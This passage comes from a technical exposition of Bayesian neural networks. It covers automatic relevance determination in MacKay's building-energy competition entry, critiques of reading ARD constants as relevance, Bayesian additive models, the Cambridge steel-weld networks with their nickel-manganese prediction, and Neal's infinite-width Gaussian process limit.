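If ŵ is smaller than its standard error, no positive α satisfies the equation. The evidence then keeps rising as α grows, so the best α is infinite. *Efficient Network Automatic Relevance Determination* (2025) derives the corresponding threshold for linear regression with several outputs and uses it to delete inputs during fitting.

MacKay's re-estimation formula approaches these values step by step. Suppose s = 0.1 and α starts at 1. For a useful input with ŵ = 0.5, α moves to 4.04, then 4.16, and settles near 4.17, where the weight is 96% of its best-fitting value. For a useless input with ŵ = 0.05, α rises to 404, then to 2,016, and then grows about fourfold each round. After two rounds the weight is less than 5% of its best-fitting value.

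The threshold is lenient, because the estimated weight of a useless input exceeds its standard error about 32% of the time by chance alone. Nearly a third of useless inputs in such a model would therefore keep a finite constant. A weight 1.5 standard errors from zero would keep 56% of its value. ARD limits the damage from useless inputs, but a finite constant doesn't prove that an input matters. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of the method, describes the result as effective rather than exact sparsity.

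MacKay cautioned that maximising a probability over many constants at once can give values that are unrepresentative of the whole distribution. He expected the joint maximum to be safe here because he thought the relevances of different inputs would be roughly independent. Neal's version avoids the maximisation by sampling the constants along with the weights. Neal also found the Bayesian approach effective at determining which inputs were relevant.

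### The entry and its scores

Part A of the competition supplied hourly records of temperature, humidity, sunlight and wind, and of the building's use of electricity, cooling water and heating water, from September to December 1989. The three kinds of use were the targets, each with 2,926 training points. Entrants then received the weather for the next 54 days and had to predict 1,282 points per target. Part B concerned sunlight, and was much easier because its test points came from gaps within the training period.

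MacKay did not know how long the building took to respond to the weather, so he included moving averages of every weather variable over 2.5, 24 and 72 hours, and of temperature over 144 hours. Other inputs indicated holidays and encoded the time of day, week and year. Each network had 28 constants, too many to set by trial and error, but evidence maximisation adjusted them all in one run that took about a day on a 1990s workstation.

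The evidence worked less well for comparing trained networks. MacKay had trained about twenty for each target, with different starting weights and mostly four to eight hidden units, but their evidence was numerically difficult to calculate, so he ranked them by their error on a validation set. Like Thodberg, he averaged the best networks into a committee, in imitation of a Bayesian average over models. He also used validation error to choose the committee's size, which was nine for cooling water. Every committee did significantly better on the validation set than any of its members.

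MacKay used the evidence to set the constants within each network and held-out data to choose among the networks. This lost him one advantage he had claimed for the method, that all the data can be used for training. He trained on a random quarter of the hours and used most of the rest for validation. The validation hours therefore lay among the training hours, while the test period came after both, and a network that interpolates well may not extrapolate well. MacKay suspected that his networks had overfitted local trends in the training months.

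The competition score was the coefficient of variation, the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the target's average. To see how much ARD had contributed, MacKay later continued training the networks in his part A committees, using only three decay constants. The table gives their scores under "ARD off".

| Target | MacKay's entry | ARD off | Runner-up | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
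| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| Sunlight (part B) | 3.2 | not tested | 2.75 | 6.2 |

MacKay's four scores average 10.4%. *Predicting hourly building energy usage*, by the organisers Kreider and Haberl (1994), gives a similar figure of 10.5% for the winner. Cai puts the field at roughly 150 entrants, and the runner-up averaged 14.5%. Nearly all of the gap between the top two comes from heating water. On the other three targets, their averages are 8.8% and 9.2%.

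Heating water is also the only target on which the networks did better with ARD off. If MacKay had entered the ARD-off networks in part A and kept his part B entry, he would have averaged 10.6% and still won comfortably. The ARD-off networks started from weights that ARD had shaped and used inputs that MacKay had chosen with its help, so this result does not show that ARD was useless. He thought ARD may have helped most by leading him to include long time delays.

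The test set is a crude basis for comparing the two versions. For each target in part A, at least 70% of the difference in mean squared error between them comes from the average error over the whole period. A change in the building could shift that average in either direction, favouring whichever version happened to err the other way. MacKay also thought that other effects dominated the test errors.

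The networks did between 5% and 30% worse on the validation set when he switched ARD off, while networks he retrained with ARD did not overfit. This is better evidence for ARD, but he had picked these networks for their low validation error, so almost any change was likely to raise it.

### What the constants indicated

When predicting the heating water data, MacKay examined each input's α together with its γ, the number of effective parameters among its weights. He called these values "at least a qualitative indication" of relevance. The time of year and the current temperature were the most relevant inputs. The holiday indicator, the time of day, current sunlight and wind, and the 144-hour average of temperature were also highly relevant. Current humidity was not highly relevant, but its 72-hour average was. None of the 2.5-hour averages seemed especially relevant. The importance of the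 long averages makes sense if the building took days to warm up or cool down.

MacKay's networks also predicted that heating water would depend on temperature quite differently in the test period than in the training months. The prediction surprised him, but it turned out to be correct. Most other entrants' forecasts for this target had a large bias, with a median of 27%. He concluded that his networks had found real structure in the data.

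The constants only partly reveal that structure. A high relevance for the time of year is consistent with a seasonal shift, but does not show the shift's direction or cause. MacKay encoded the time of year as a cosine. If the cosine peaked at New Year, January and February had the same values as December and November, so the networks may have carried forward the relation between temperature and heating that they had fitted to the last weeks of the training data.

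Part B is a cleaner check because its physics is simple. The task was to use readings from four fixed light sensors to predict the reading of a fifth that turned to follow the sun. Past readings and the day of the week should not help. MacKay had not realised what the data were, and spent some time trying various time-delayed inputs. The constants that ARD gave to the delayed inputs and the time of week marked these inputs as irrelevant, and he removed them, as he put it, "without physical comprehension of the problem".

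### Students, burst pipes and a department that moved

MacKay's electricity forecasts were too high by 50 kilowatts on average, about 8% of the building's use. After the competition he learned that the building was a large university engineering centre in Texas. The staff holiday had ended on 1 January, but the students stayed away for another couple of weeks. The computer science department had also moved out between the training and test periods. Both would have reduced electricity use. Some glitches in the records came from cold-water pipes that had burst in a frost.

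People who knew the building explained the error. No analysis of the weights or the constants could have uncovered their explanation, because none of the inputs recorded who was in the building. The holiday indicator followed the calendar, and the other inputs described the weather and the time.

MacKay calculated that using 50 kilowatts less electricity would produce 170,000 British thermal units less waste heat per hour, so the building should have needed that much less cooling or that much more heating. Heating water did exceed his forecast, by about 200,000 units, but cooling water exceeded its forecast by a similar amount, which the missing students and computers do not explain.

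The noise model excluded errors of this kind because it treated each hour's error as independent of the next. On the training data a typical electricity error was 28 kilowatts, and if such errors were independent, their average over 1,282 hours would typically be about 0.8 kilowatts. An average of 50 kilowatts is a clear sign that the model was misspecified. MacKay recommended a model in which errors persist from hour to hour and outliers can occur (he had removed the worst outliers by hand). Such a model would have allowed for an error lasting weeks and could have corrected later forecasts as new readings came in. It would not have done much better in the competition, because all the forecasts were due in advance.

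### Whether a constant measures relevance

Lampinen and Vehtari (2001), in *Bayesian Approach for Neural Networks*, distinguished two senses in which an input can be important. An input's predictive importance is how much the error on new data rises when the model omits that input. Its causal importance, as they use the term, is how much the network's output changes when the input changes. This second measure describes the network and may not match cause and effect in the system that produced the data.

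An ARD constant depends on the size of the weights leaving an input, which doesn't directly measure how much the input affects the output or how much losing it would harm predictions. Suppose two inputs each range from −3 to 3. The first has an almost linear effect through a hidden unit, 10 tanh(0.1x), which stays within about 3% of x. The second has a sharp step as its effect, 1.8 tanh(3x). The two effects vary by about the same amount over the data, so losing either input would do similar harm. But the weights leaving the inputs are 0.1 and 3. If each prior variance 1/α matched the square of its weight, the first input would have an α 900 times as large as the second and would look almost irrelevant.

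Lampinen and Vehtari produced this fault in a real network. They set its constants by evidence maximisation, using a target that was the sum of eight functions, one for each input. The functions ranged from nearly linear to strongly curved, but all had the same variance, so the inputs were equally important for prediction. Yet judging by the constants, the inputs with nearly linear effects were the least relevant. The constants matched the average curvature of each effect more closely than its slope or the error from leaving the input out.

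ARD has the same weakness in Gaussian processes, where it gives each input a length-scale, roughly the distance one must move along that input before the function changes much. Users read a short length-scale as high relevance. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, fitted 200 simulated data sets of 300 points each, again with eight equally relevant inputs. The length-scales made the near-linear inputs look far less important than the curved ones. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, added that the data mainly determine the ratio between the length-scales and the overall size of the function, so each length-scale alone is a noisy measure of relevance.

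These critics accept ARD as a prior. Piironen and Vehtari note that separate length-scales often improve the fit, and Lampinen and Vehtari recommend ARD unless one has reason to believe that all inputs have equally curved effects. But they object to inferring an input's relevance from its constant. For example, the humidity in MacKay's building may have had no effect on heating, or a modest and nearly straight-line one, and one could not tell which from its constant alone.

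Better measures work with predictions instead of parameters. Piironen and Vehtari fit a model with all the inputs, then look for a smaller model whose predictions stay as close as possible to the full model's. In the eight-input example, this method rated all the inputs equally. On three real data sets, it came close to the full model's accuracy with fewer inputs than a ranking by length-scale needed. The search took between 40 minutes and 15 hours, whereas fitting the full model already gives the length-scales. Paananen and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. They shift one input at a time and measure how far the predictions move. Their measures were nearly equal for all eight inputs when the inputs had a Gaussian distribution, but still somewhat higher for inputs with curved effects when the inputs were uniform.

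Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a data set contains the same measurement twice, with constants α₁ and α₂. Each hidden unit responds only to the sum of the two weights, which has prior variance 1/α₁ + 1/α₂, so the evidence depends only on this total variance. If the best total is 4, the evidence is equally high whether either copy has all of it or each has 2. An optimiser might switch off either copy, and a reader of its constants would conclude that the measurement was irrelevant. MacKay's moving averages of temperature over 24, 72 and 144 hours were not identical, but they must have overlapped heavily, so his assumption that relevances are roughly independent is doubtful for them, as is any fine distinction between those time-scales.

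Penny and Roberts (1999), in *Bayesian neural networks for classification*, tested the approach on four synthetic and four real problems. ARD helped only in networks with many hidden units and on data with many irrelevant inputs, though it also worked as a way to remove inputs. The evidence was a tenable guide to choosing a model only when training examples outnumbered weights by five or ten to one, and with that many examples cross-validation was a viable alternative. MacKay fell below this threshold, with about 730 training points per target, or 3.4 per weight for a network with 25 inputs and eight hidden units (217 weights). The threshold comes from classification problems, however, and may not apply exactly to predicting energy use. Penny and Roberts were more positive about committees of Bayesian networks, which matched the best alternative methods on the real data with very little human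 intervention.

### One small network per input

A single constant reveals nothing about the shape of an input's effect. A neural additive model, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the shape visible by passing each input through its own small network and adding the results:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_D(x_D)

One can plot each f_d as a curve. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, combined this design with ARD. They gave all the weights θ_d of each subnetwork a Gaussian prior with its own constant α_d, and during training they adjusted the constants to maximise a Laplace approximation to the evidence. At the maximum,

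α_d ‖θ_d‖² = P − α_d Tr Σ_d

where P is the number of weights in the subnetwork and Σ_d is their posterior covariance matrix. The right-hand side is γ for that subnetwork, so this is MacKay's condition of 1992 with a whole subnetwork in place of a group of weights. A large α_d flattens the curve for input d. Since θ_d includes the subnetwork's output weights, the bias against linear effects should be weaker than in the original ARD, and a reader can check the curve directly.

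The Bayesian version predicted test data better than the ordinary additive network on 13 of 14 standard data sets and equally well on the other. Bouchiat and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from measurements taken in the first 24 hours. On 14,960 patients from the MIMIC-III database, the Bayesian version ranked a patient who died above one who survived 79.6% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary network. LightGBM, a decision-tree method in which all inputs can interact, reached 80.6%. On HiRID, a larger database, the Bayesian version's gain over the ordinary network was only half a percentage point. Its curves were also smoother, and medical experts the team consulted found the displayed ones consistent with medical knowledge.

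The model's curve for the patients' blood bicarbonate was flat. Bicarbonate is clinically important because it helps to reveal an excess of acid in the blood. But the data also included the anion gap, which doctors calculate partly from bicarbonate, and Bouchiat and colleagues found that the anion gap alone captured the associated risk well enough. The flat curve means that bicarbonate added nothing to this model once the other measurements were included, not that every bicarbonate level is safe.

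Correlation between inputs also makes the error bars too narrow. The approximation treats the weights of different subnetworks as independent, so that the uncertainty in a prediction can be divided among the inputs. In effect, it calculates the uncertainty in each curve as if the other curves were known. For two inputs with linear effects, a correlation of 0.95 and a weak prior, this makes the error bar on each effect less than a third of its proper width. The error bars are therefore least reliable when two inputs are so strongly correlated that the data barely determine how to divide the effect between them.

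Additive models miss interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. To find candidates, Bouchiat and colleagues fitted a separate approximation that includes correlations between subnetworks, chose the ten most strongly correlated pairs and trained a joint network for each. This raised the MIMIC-III figure to 80.2%. One pair showed a higher risk for patients with many white blood cells and few platelets, which fits a known disorder. Another combined slow blood clotting with low oxygen, and the researchers found no earlier study of this combination. A strong correlation can also arise because two inputs rise and fall together without interacting, so the selected pairs are suggestions for further study.

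Several recent additive models select inputs without using the evidence. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) and *BAM* (2026) both feed each subnetwork a weighted mixture of all the inputs, and training gradually concentrates the weight on one input or a pair. This helps when there are too many possible pairs to give each its own network, but the user must decide in advance how many subnetworks to use. Original ARD also remains in use, which Cai attributes to the fact that it takes little computation and has universal software support. *Bayesian and Classical Feature Ranking for Interpretable BLDC Fault Diagnosis* (2026) applies it to faults in electric motors, but ranks each input by the posterior probability that its coefficient exceeds a small threshold, not by its constant. Its model is a logistic regression, where each input has a single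 coefficient, so the bias towards curved effects does not arise.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model*, stay closer to Neal. Their model is a sum of components, each of which depends on its own subset of the inputs, and they sample the number of components and the subsets along with the weights. The prior makes each extra component less probable. They proved that with enough data the posterior concentrates on the true function and on each of its components. To find interactions among three or more inputs without listing them all, the sampler often copies an existing component's subset and adds one input. It can also replace one input in a subset with another, so when two inputs are nearly interchangeable, the samples can include some models with the first and some with the second. Evidence maximisation would instead return a single set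 of constants and might switch one of the two inputs off.

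## Steel welds at Cambridge: reading a learned function and testing it in the laboratory

MacKay also worked with metallurgists, who can test a doubtful prediction by making the metal and breaking it. In *The Impact Toughness of C–Mn Steel Arc–Welds* (1995), Bhadeshia, MacKay and Svensson fitted a network to data from 181 steel welds, then changed its inputs one at a time to see how the predicted toughness responded. A few years later, Bhadeshia's group at Cambridge used a larger network of the same kind to make a prediction about nickel that contradicted general opinion, and the Swedish welding company ESAB made the welds to test it.

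### Fourteen inputs and 181 welds

Toughness here means the energy a notched steel bar absorbs as it breaks in the Charpy test, a standard impact test. The welds came from ESAB's laboratories, and their toughness ranged from 4 to 215 joules. The inputs were the welding process, the yield strength (the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently), the concentrations of eight elements, the test temperature and three measures of the microstructure, which is the arrangement of crystals visible under a microscope. One of these measures was the percentage of acicular ferrite, a disordered mass of fine iron plates that tends to deflect cracks.

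With four hidden units, the network had 65 adjustable parameters, which the researchers fitted to 100 welds chosen at random. They used evidence maximisation to set the noise level and the 16 decay constants of an ARD prior. But they chose four hidden units because that gave the lowest error on the other 81 welds, so the good fit to those welds is not quite an independent check.

A hundred welds for 65 weights is about 1.5 examples per weight, half of what MacKay thought the Gaussian approximation needed. Bhadeshia (2009) later argued in a review, *Neural Networks and Information in Materials Science*, that the amount of data matters less when a network has error bars. Too few data produce wide bars, and the user can decide whether the prediction is still useful. He cites a network that needed only six measurements to recover a relationship expected from theory between the deformation of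 a stainless steel and a change in its crystal structure. The argument works if the error bars are sound, but a shortage of data also makes the approximation behind them less reliable.

### Why carbon looked unimportant

The researchers first plotted σ_w for each input, which is the typical size of weight that the input's decay constant allows. It was large for the welding process, yield strength, nitrogen and acicular ferrite. It was small for carbon, which was surprising because carbon strongly affects the strength and microstructure of steel.

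They explained that strength and microstructure were already inputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra 0.01% of carbon raises the yield strength by 5 megapascals and does nothing else, and that each extra megapascal lowers toughness by 0.4 joules. Every extra 0.01% of carbon then reduces toughness by 2 joules. But a network that also receives the yield strength can predict toughness perfectly while ignoring carbon, so varying carbon at a fixed yield strength does not change its prediction. That prediction is correct if some other change to the weld cancels carbon's effect on strength, but a welder who only adds carbon will get a less tough weld.

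The whole effect of a change in composition includes the resulting changes in strength and microstructure. The researchers calculated these with a separate physical model of how welds transform as they cool, and fed the results to the network. As manganese rose from 0.5% to 2.0%, the calculated yield strength rose from 403 to 539 megapascals and the acicular ferrite from 35% to 67%. The network then predicted that manganese would lower toughness at the higher temperatures, where stronger steel absorbs less energy as it tears. At low temperatures, where acicular ferrite helps, predicted toughness rose until manganese reached about 1.5%, an optimum also seen in earlier experiments. The researchers explained the curves they obtained by varying carbon in the same way.

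These curves support the explanation, but nobody could have inferred it from carbon's constant alone, because a small constant can also mean that an input has a nearly straight-line effect, as the critics of ARD showed. The researchers could have tested the explanation more directly by retraining the network without strength and microstructure to see whether carbon became important, but they did not report doing so. They also gave reasons why other inputs looked unimportant. For example, phosphorus and sulphur often embrittle steel only after a heat treatment that these welds had not received, and the test temperatures covered a range of only 80 °C. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers gave them after seeing the chart and might have found equally plausible reasons for a different one.

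### Curves that run past the data

The welds contained between 234 and 821 parts per million of oxygen. The researchers varied only oxygen in the calculation, well beyond this range, and plotted the predicted toughness with error bars of one standard deviation. At low concentrations, predicted toughness rose with oxygen, which made no physical sense. Oxygen can toughen a weld by helping acicular ferrite to form, but the calculation held acicular ferrite constant. More oxygen should therefore have lowered toughness, because it forms oxide particles where fractures can start.

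The researchers concluded that predictions outside the data were "not terribly useful". The error bars indicated that many other curves were consistent with the data, but not that the slope was wrong. The reason to prefer a curve that slopes the other way came from knowledge of oxide particles.

Bhadeshia (2006), in *Neural Networks in Materials Science*, illustrates this kind of uncertainty with a cubic similar to MacKay's rival to "add 4". The cubic equals the straight line x + 2 at x = 2, 4 and 6, but at x = 10 it gives 7.6 instead of 12. A new measurement at 10 would help to choose between the two, whereas repeating those at 2, 4 and 6 would not. Bhadeshia therefore treats a wide error bar as a guide to where experiments are worth doing. He adds that a prediction with a wide bar may still be right.

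With 14 inputs, it is hard to know when one is extrapolating. *Performance of neural networks in materials science* (Bhadeshia, Dimitriu and colleagues, 2009) points out that staying within the range of the training data prevents extrapolation only if the data fill that range evenly. A weld with the highest carbon content in the data and the lowest strength may be unlike any real weld, even though each value is within its own range. The variance formula gives such a weld a wider error bar, because the data poorly determine the weights that matter for that combination. Far enough from the data, however, the tanh units level off near +1 or −1, so both the prediction and its error bar stop changing with distance.

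The researchers were more enthusiastic about another extrapolation in the 1995 study, calling its results "exciting". Metallurgists had often argued that acicular ferrite resists cracks better than Widmanstätten ferrite, whose plates are more regularly arranged. Welds that differ only in the proportions of the two are difficult to make, so the researchers calculated the toughness of imaginary ones. They set the proportion of a third form, allotriomorphic ferrite, to zero and replaced Widmanstätten ferrite with acicular ferrite. This improved toughness at low temperatures but not at high ones, as the argument about cracks implies. But every real weld in the data had at least 16% allotriomorphic ferrite and at most 35% Widmanstätten ferrite, whereas one imaginary weld had no allotriomorphic ferrite and 70% Widmanstätten ferrite. The curves are therefore as open to doubt as the oxygen curve,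 even though they have the expected shape.

### A prediction about nickel

In their 2009 assessment, Bhadeshia and colleagues gave 100 papers on neural networks in materials science marks out of ten. Sixty-six received one mark, for creating a model. The 1995 study received five. It estimated its uncertainty and interpreted its predictions, but did not test any of them by experiment or make the model or data available.

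The work on nickel included laboratory experiments. Metallurgists had long believed that nickel toughens this type of steel. Yet *Strong Ferritic–Steel Welds* (Bhadeshia, 2007) describes how researchers tried and failed to improve a submarine welding alloy, which contains about 3% nickel and 2% manganese, by adding more nickel. Murugananth, at Cambridge, trained new networks on about 3,300 results from a wide range of welds. *Effect of Microstructure on Mechanical Properties of High Strength Steel Weld Metals* (Keehan, 2004), a thesis from Chalmers University in Gothenburg, credits him with all the network calculations.

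*High Strength Steel Weld Metals* (Keehan, Karlsson and colleagues, 2001) described the networks and the first tests. A committee of five networks predicted toughness, and other committees predicted strength and elongation (how far the metal stretches before it breaks). For the method, the paper cites MacKay's two 1992 papers on interpolation and backpropagation networks, and Bhadeshia's 2006 account also presents the work as an application of MacKay's framework. Unlike the 1995 network, these networks did not have strength or microstructure as inputs, only the composition, the welding conditions and any heat treatment. A curve for manganese therefore included the effects that manganese has through strength and microstructure.

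Murugananth varied nickel and manganese together and drew contours of the predicted toughness at −40 °C, with a second plot for the uncertainty. More than about 1% manganese lowered toughness at every nickel concentration. With little manganese, nickel raised toughness up to a critical concentration and then lowered it.

Kang and others had partly anticipated the idea in experiments published in 2000, which Keehan and colleagues mention. Kang's group varied both nickel and manganese and found the best toughness, 55 joules at −60 °C, with high nickel and low manganese. If the database included those results, the network may have learned part of the pattern from them.

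ESAB made welds with about 7% or 9% nickel and either 2% or 0.5% manganese. The table gives four of the results.

| Nickel (%) | Manganese (%) | Yield strength (megapascals) | Energy absorbed at −40 °C (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 2.0 | 795 | 32 |
| 9.2 | 2.1 | 848 | 12 |
| 6.6 | 0.6 | 721 | 113 |
| 8.7 | 0.4 | 827 | 75 |

Keehan gives 40 joules at −40 °C as a typical requirement for offshore structures. Both low-manganese welds easily exceeded it, and both high-manganese welds failed. The toughest weld absorbed 101 joules even at −60 °C. It was also the weakest of the four, and weaker steel is usually tougher, so its lower strength may account for part of the gain in toughness. But the weld with 8.7% nickel and 0.4% manganese was stronger than the one with 7.2% nickel and 2.0% manganese, yet absorbed more than twice as much energy.

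These welds do not isolate the effect of manganese, because the low-manganese welds also had about a third less molybdenum and less than half as much chromium, which tends to reduce toughness. Giving the networks the exact composition of each weld can allow for such differences. Keehan and colleagues did this for yield strength, tensile strength and elongation in the first five welds, and 13 of the 15 measurements fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. Accurate Gaussian error bars would include about ten of the 15, so these bars were, if anything, slightly too wide.

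The toughness predictions were less precise. Keehan, Karlsson and colleagues report in *New Developments with C–Mn–Ni in High Strength Steel Weld Metals* that the contours were broadly right but underestimated the toughness of welds with 7% nickel and 0.5% manganese. The networks had also predicted that more carbon would strengthen such welds with little loss of toughness. A weld with 0.11% carbon had a yield strength of 912 megapascals, the highest in the series, and absorbed over 60 joules even at −100 °C.

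### The cause of the brittleness

As a weld cools, its crystals change structure. They can form bainite, which grows as thin platelets, or, at lower temperatures, martensite, which is usually harder. In *Microstructural and mechanical effects of nickel and manganese* (2002), Keehan, Andrén and colleagues attributed the brittleness of the high-manganese welds mainly to martensite. That explanation became harder to defend when the weld with 0.11% carbon turned out to be mostly martensite but reasonably tough.

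Keehan and his collaborators examined the welds at higher resolution and found unusually coarse plates in those with high manganese. They identified these as coalesced bainite, which metallurgists had not previously seen in welds. It forms when neighbouring platelets with the same crystal orientation merge into one large plate. A crack can run straight through such a plate because the plate has no boundaries between differently oriented crystals to deflect it.

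Platelets merge in this way when bainite starts to form at a temperature only slightly above the martensite start temperature. Nickel and manganese lower both temperatures, but they lower the bainite temperature more. In standard empirical formulas, each 1% of manganese lowers the bainite temperature by about 90 °C and the martensite temperature by 30 °C. Each 1% of nickel lowers them by about 37 °C and 18 °C. With 7% nickel and 2% manganese, the two temperatures are close together. Cutting manganese to 0.5% moves them about 90 °C further apart, and ordinary bainite can form instead. This explains why the effect of nickel depends on manganese.

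Keehan and colleagues thought another reason the high-manganese welds were brittle was that reheating had toughened them less than usual. Each new layer of weld metal reheats the layers below it, which normally softens and toughens them. Nickel and manganese reduce this effect by lowering the temperature at which the reheated metal changes structure again.

Neither process was visible in the network, which had no input for microstructure. In his 2009 review, Bhadeshia wrote that the network "does not of course indicate a mechanism". It did predict that high concentrations of nickel toughen a weld only when manganese is low, which was specific enough to determine which welds to make. Mechanical tests confirmed the prediction, and microscopy and existing theory about bainite explained it.

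Bhadeshia also described the discovery of coalesced bainite in welds as a direct consequence of the network modelling. The predictions did lead to the welds in which the microscopists found it, but another flexible regression method might have found the same interaction in the same data. MacKay's framework helped to prevent overfitting and supplied error bars where the data were sparse. They were probably sparse at 7% nickel, since the average nickel content in a larger database that the group used later was only 0.88%.

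### Energies below zero

That database, of 5,973 test results, comes from *Optimization of Neural Network for Charpy Toughness of Steel Welds* (2009), by Pak, Jang and colleagues, including Bhadeshia. The paper is about how these networks can predict that a bar will absorb a negative amount of energy, which is impossible. They can do so because their output is a weighted sum with no lower limit. The Gaussian noise model also allows negative energies. If the predicted toughness is 10 joules and the standard deviation is 20 joules, it gives a probability of about 31% to energies below zero.

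Pak and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a network on a logarithmic function of the energy that confined predictions between zero and a chosen maximum. They tested two maxima by extrapolating to very high test temperatures, where toughness should level off. With a maximum of 357 joules, the highest value they had measured, the prediction levelled off at exactly that limit. With a maximum ten times as high, it fell to about zero. All the training data then lay in the bottom tenth of the permitted range, and the network extrapolated as though toughness were always low.

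The choice of maximum had no physical basis, yet it determined the prediction. The researchers abandoned the limits, returned to raw energies and advised care in interpreting the results. Similar transformations had worked for other quantities, such as the fraction of a metal that has changed structure. That fraction must lie between zero and one, and the theory of such changes leads to a double logarithm of it. No comparable theory was available to guide the choice of function for toughness.

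Bhadeshia and colleagues also warned in their assessment that a network may learn false correlations and so be unsafe to use. They recommended comparing its trends with known science and testing some of its predictions in new conditions. A narrow error bar does not replace either check, because a false correlation can produce one if it is consistent throughout the data.

### From welds to other alloys

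Only one paper in that assessment received full marks. It described a steel for car bodies that Bhadeshia's group designed by combining a network with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates found so far. Steels of this type usually need more than 1% silicon, which can spoil the surface. The group searched for a composition with less silicon that kept the other desired properties. They then made the steel and measured a tensile strength of about 1,000 megapascals and a uniform elongation of 23%.

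Other groups at Cambridge have worked with the engine maker Rolls-Royce to design nickel alloys using neural networks. *Design of a nickel-base superalloy using a neural network*, by Conduit, Jones and colleagues, describes a method that searches for compositions and heat treatments that satisfy up to eleven criteria at once. In *Design of a Ni-based superalloy for laser repair applications*, Markanday, Conduit and colleagues (2022) used a network to design an alloy that performed better than the existing nickel alloy IN718 in repairs where a laser melts metal powder onto a part.

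*Probabilistic neural network identification of an alloy for direct laser deposition* describes the design of an alloy for a related process, with only ten measurements of how easily an alloy could be processed. The designers had a large database of thermal resistance, and used the relationship between the two properties to guide the extrapolation. They chose the composition most likely to meet all their targets, which included cost, density and fatigue life. Experiments confirmed that its physical properties suited the process better than those of the commercial alternatives.

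## Infinitely wide networks: what a prior on weights says about functions

Neal (1994) argued that a prior on weights has no direct meaning and matters only through the prior over functions that it implies. Hardly anyone has an opinion about the weight between an input and a hidden unit, though a metallurgist may have one about how toughness varies with nickel. One can see the implied prior by repeatedly drawing weights from the prior and plotting the function that the network computes. Neal showed that the random functions of a very wide network follow a Gaussian process, in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Predictions then have an exact formula, which shows how much each training example contributes. But the formula does not include hidden features, which many people had regarded as the reason for using a neural network.

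### From random weights to a Gaussian process

Take a network with one output and H hidden units:

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j h(x; u_j)

Here u_j contains the weights and the constant leading into hidden unit j, v_j is the weight leading out of it, and h is a bounded S-shaped function such as tanh. All the weights are drawn independently with mean zero. Every u_j has the same distribution, b is Gaussian with variance σ_b², and each v_j has variance ω²/H.

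At a single input x, unit j contributes v_j h(x; u_j), which has mean zero and variance (ω²/H) E[h(x; u)²]. The H contributions are independent, so their variances add up to ω² E[h(x; u)²], whatever H is. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent contributions approaches a Gaussian, so f(x) becomes Gaussian as H grows. The argument also works for several inputs at once. Apart from b, any weighted sum of f(x₁), …, f(x_m) is again a sum of H independent contributions, so it also becomes Gaussian, and this is what it means for the values to be jointly Gaussian. The random function therefore tends to a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance

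C(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E_u[h(x; u) h(x′; u)].

Products of contributions from two different units drop out, because the output weights are independent and have mean zero.

The variance of the output weights has to shrink as 1/H. If it stayed fixed, a network with 1,000 hidden units would typically produce outputs ten times as large as those of a network with ten. The weight-decay constant for the output weights must therefore grow in proportion to H. With this scaling, adding units to a wide network barely changes which functions the prior favours, and Neal concluded that we don't need to limit a network's size to avoid overfitting. MacKay's later approval of models the size of a house makes sense under such a prior.

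Neal's proof did not give the covariance function in a form that one could compute. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived it for two types of hidden unit. One type uses the error function erf, whose graph is very similar to that of tanh. Let the weights into each unit be Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and let x̃ be the input with a 1 placed in front of it for the constant. Then

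E_u[h(x; u) h(x′; u)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2x̃ᵀΣx̃′ / √((1 + 2x̃ᵀΣx̃)(1 + 2x̃′ᵀΣx̃′)) ).

Williams pointed out that, paradoxically, an infinite network can be easier to compute with than a finite one. Bayesian prediction with a finite network requires long sampling runs like Neal's, while the infinite network only requires inverting a matrix with one row per training example. When Williams compared the two on data with a single input variable, finite networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units to perform like the infinite one, though ten were sometimes enough.

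### Predictions as weighted sums of the training targets

Suppose that each of n training targets equals the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let t be the list of targets, K the n × n matrix of covariances between the training inputs, and k the list of covariances between a new input x* and each training input. The prediction for f(x*) is Gaussian, with mean and variance

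ŷ = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ t

s² = C(x*, x*) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k.

The mean is a weighted sum of the training targets, and the weights are the entries of (K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

In an example with one input, σ_b = 0, ω = 1, σ² = 0.01 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, the two training examples have target 1 at x = −1 and target 2 at x = 1. Williams's formula gives a covariance of 0.59 for each training point with itself and exactly zero between the two. K + σ²I therefore has 0.60 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the weight on each target is the new input's covariance with that training input, divided by 0.60. At x = 2 the covariances are −0.17 and 0.60, so the prediction is −0.29 × 1 + 1.00 × 2 = 1.71.

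| New input | Weight on the target at −1 | Weight on the target at 1 | Prediction | Error bar (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.97 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.29 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 0.28 |
| Very large | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The predicted curve is smooth because neighbouring inputs have similar covariances with the training points, and so put similar weights on the targets. The prediction falls to 0.73 far to the right and −0.73 far to the left, although both targets are positive. The sign change comes from the prior. Without an output constant, every function in this prior has opposite values at its two ends, because each S-shaped unit does. Choosing a positive σ_b² would change the extrapolation while hardly affecting the fit at the two training points. The error bar of 0.61 shows that the extrapolation is uncertain, though it is still narrower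 than the value of 1 that the prior gives before any data.

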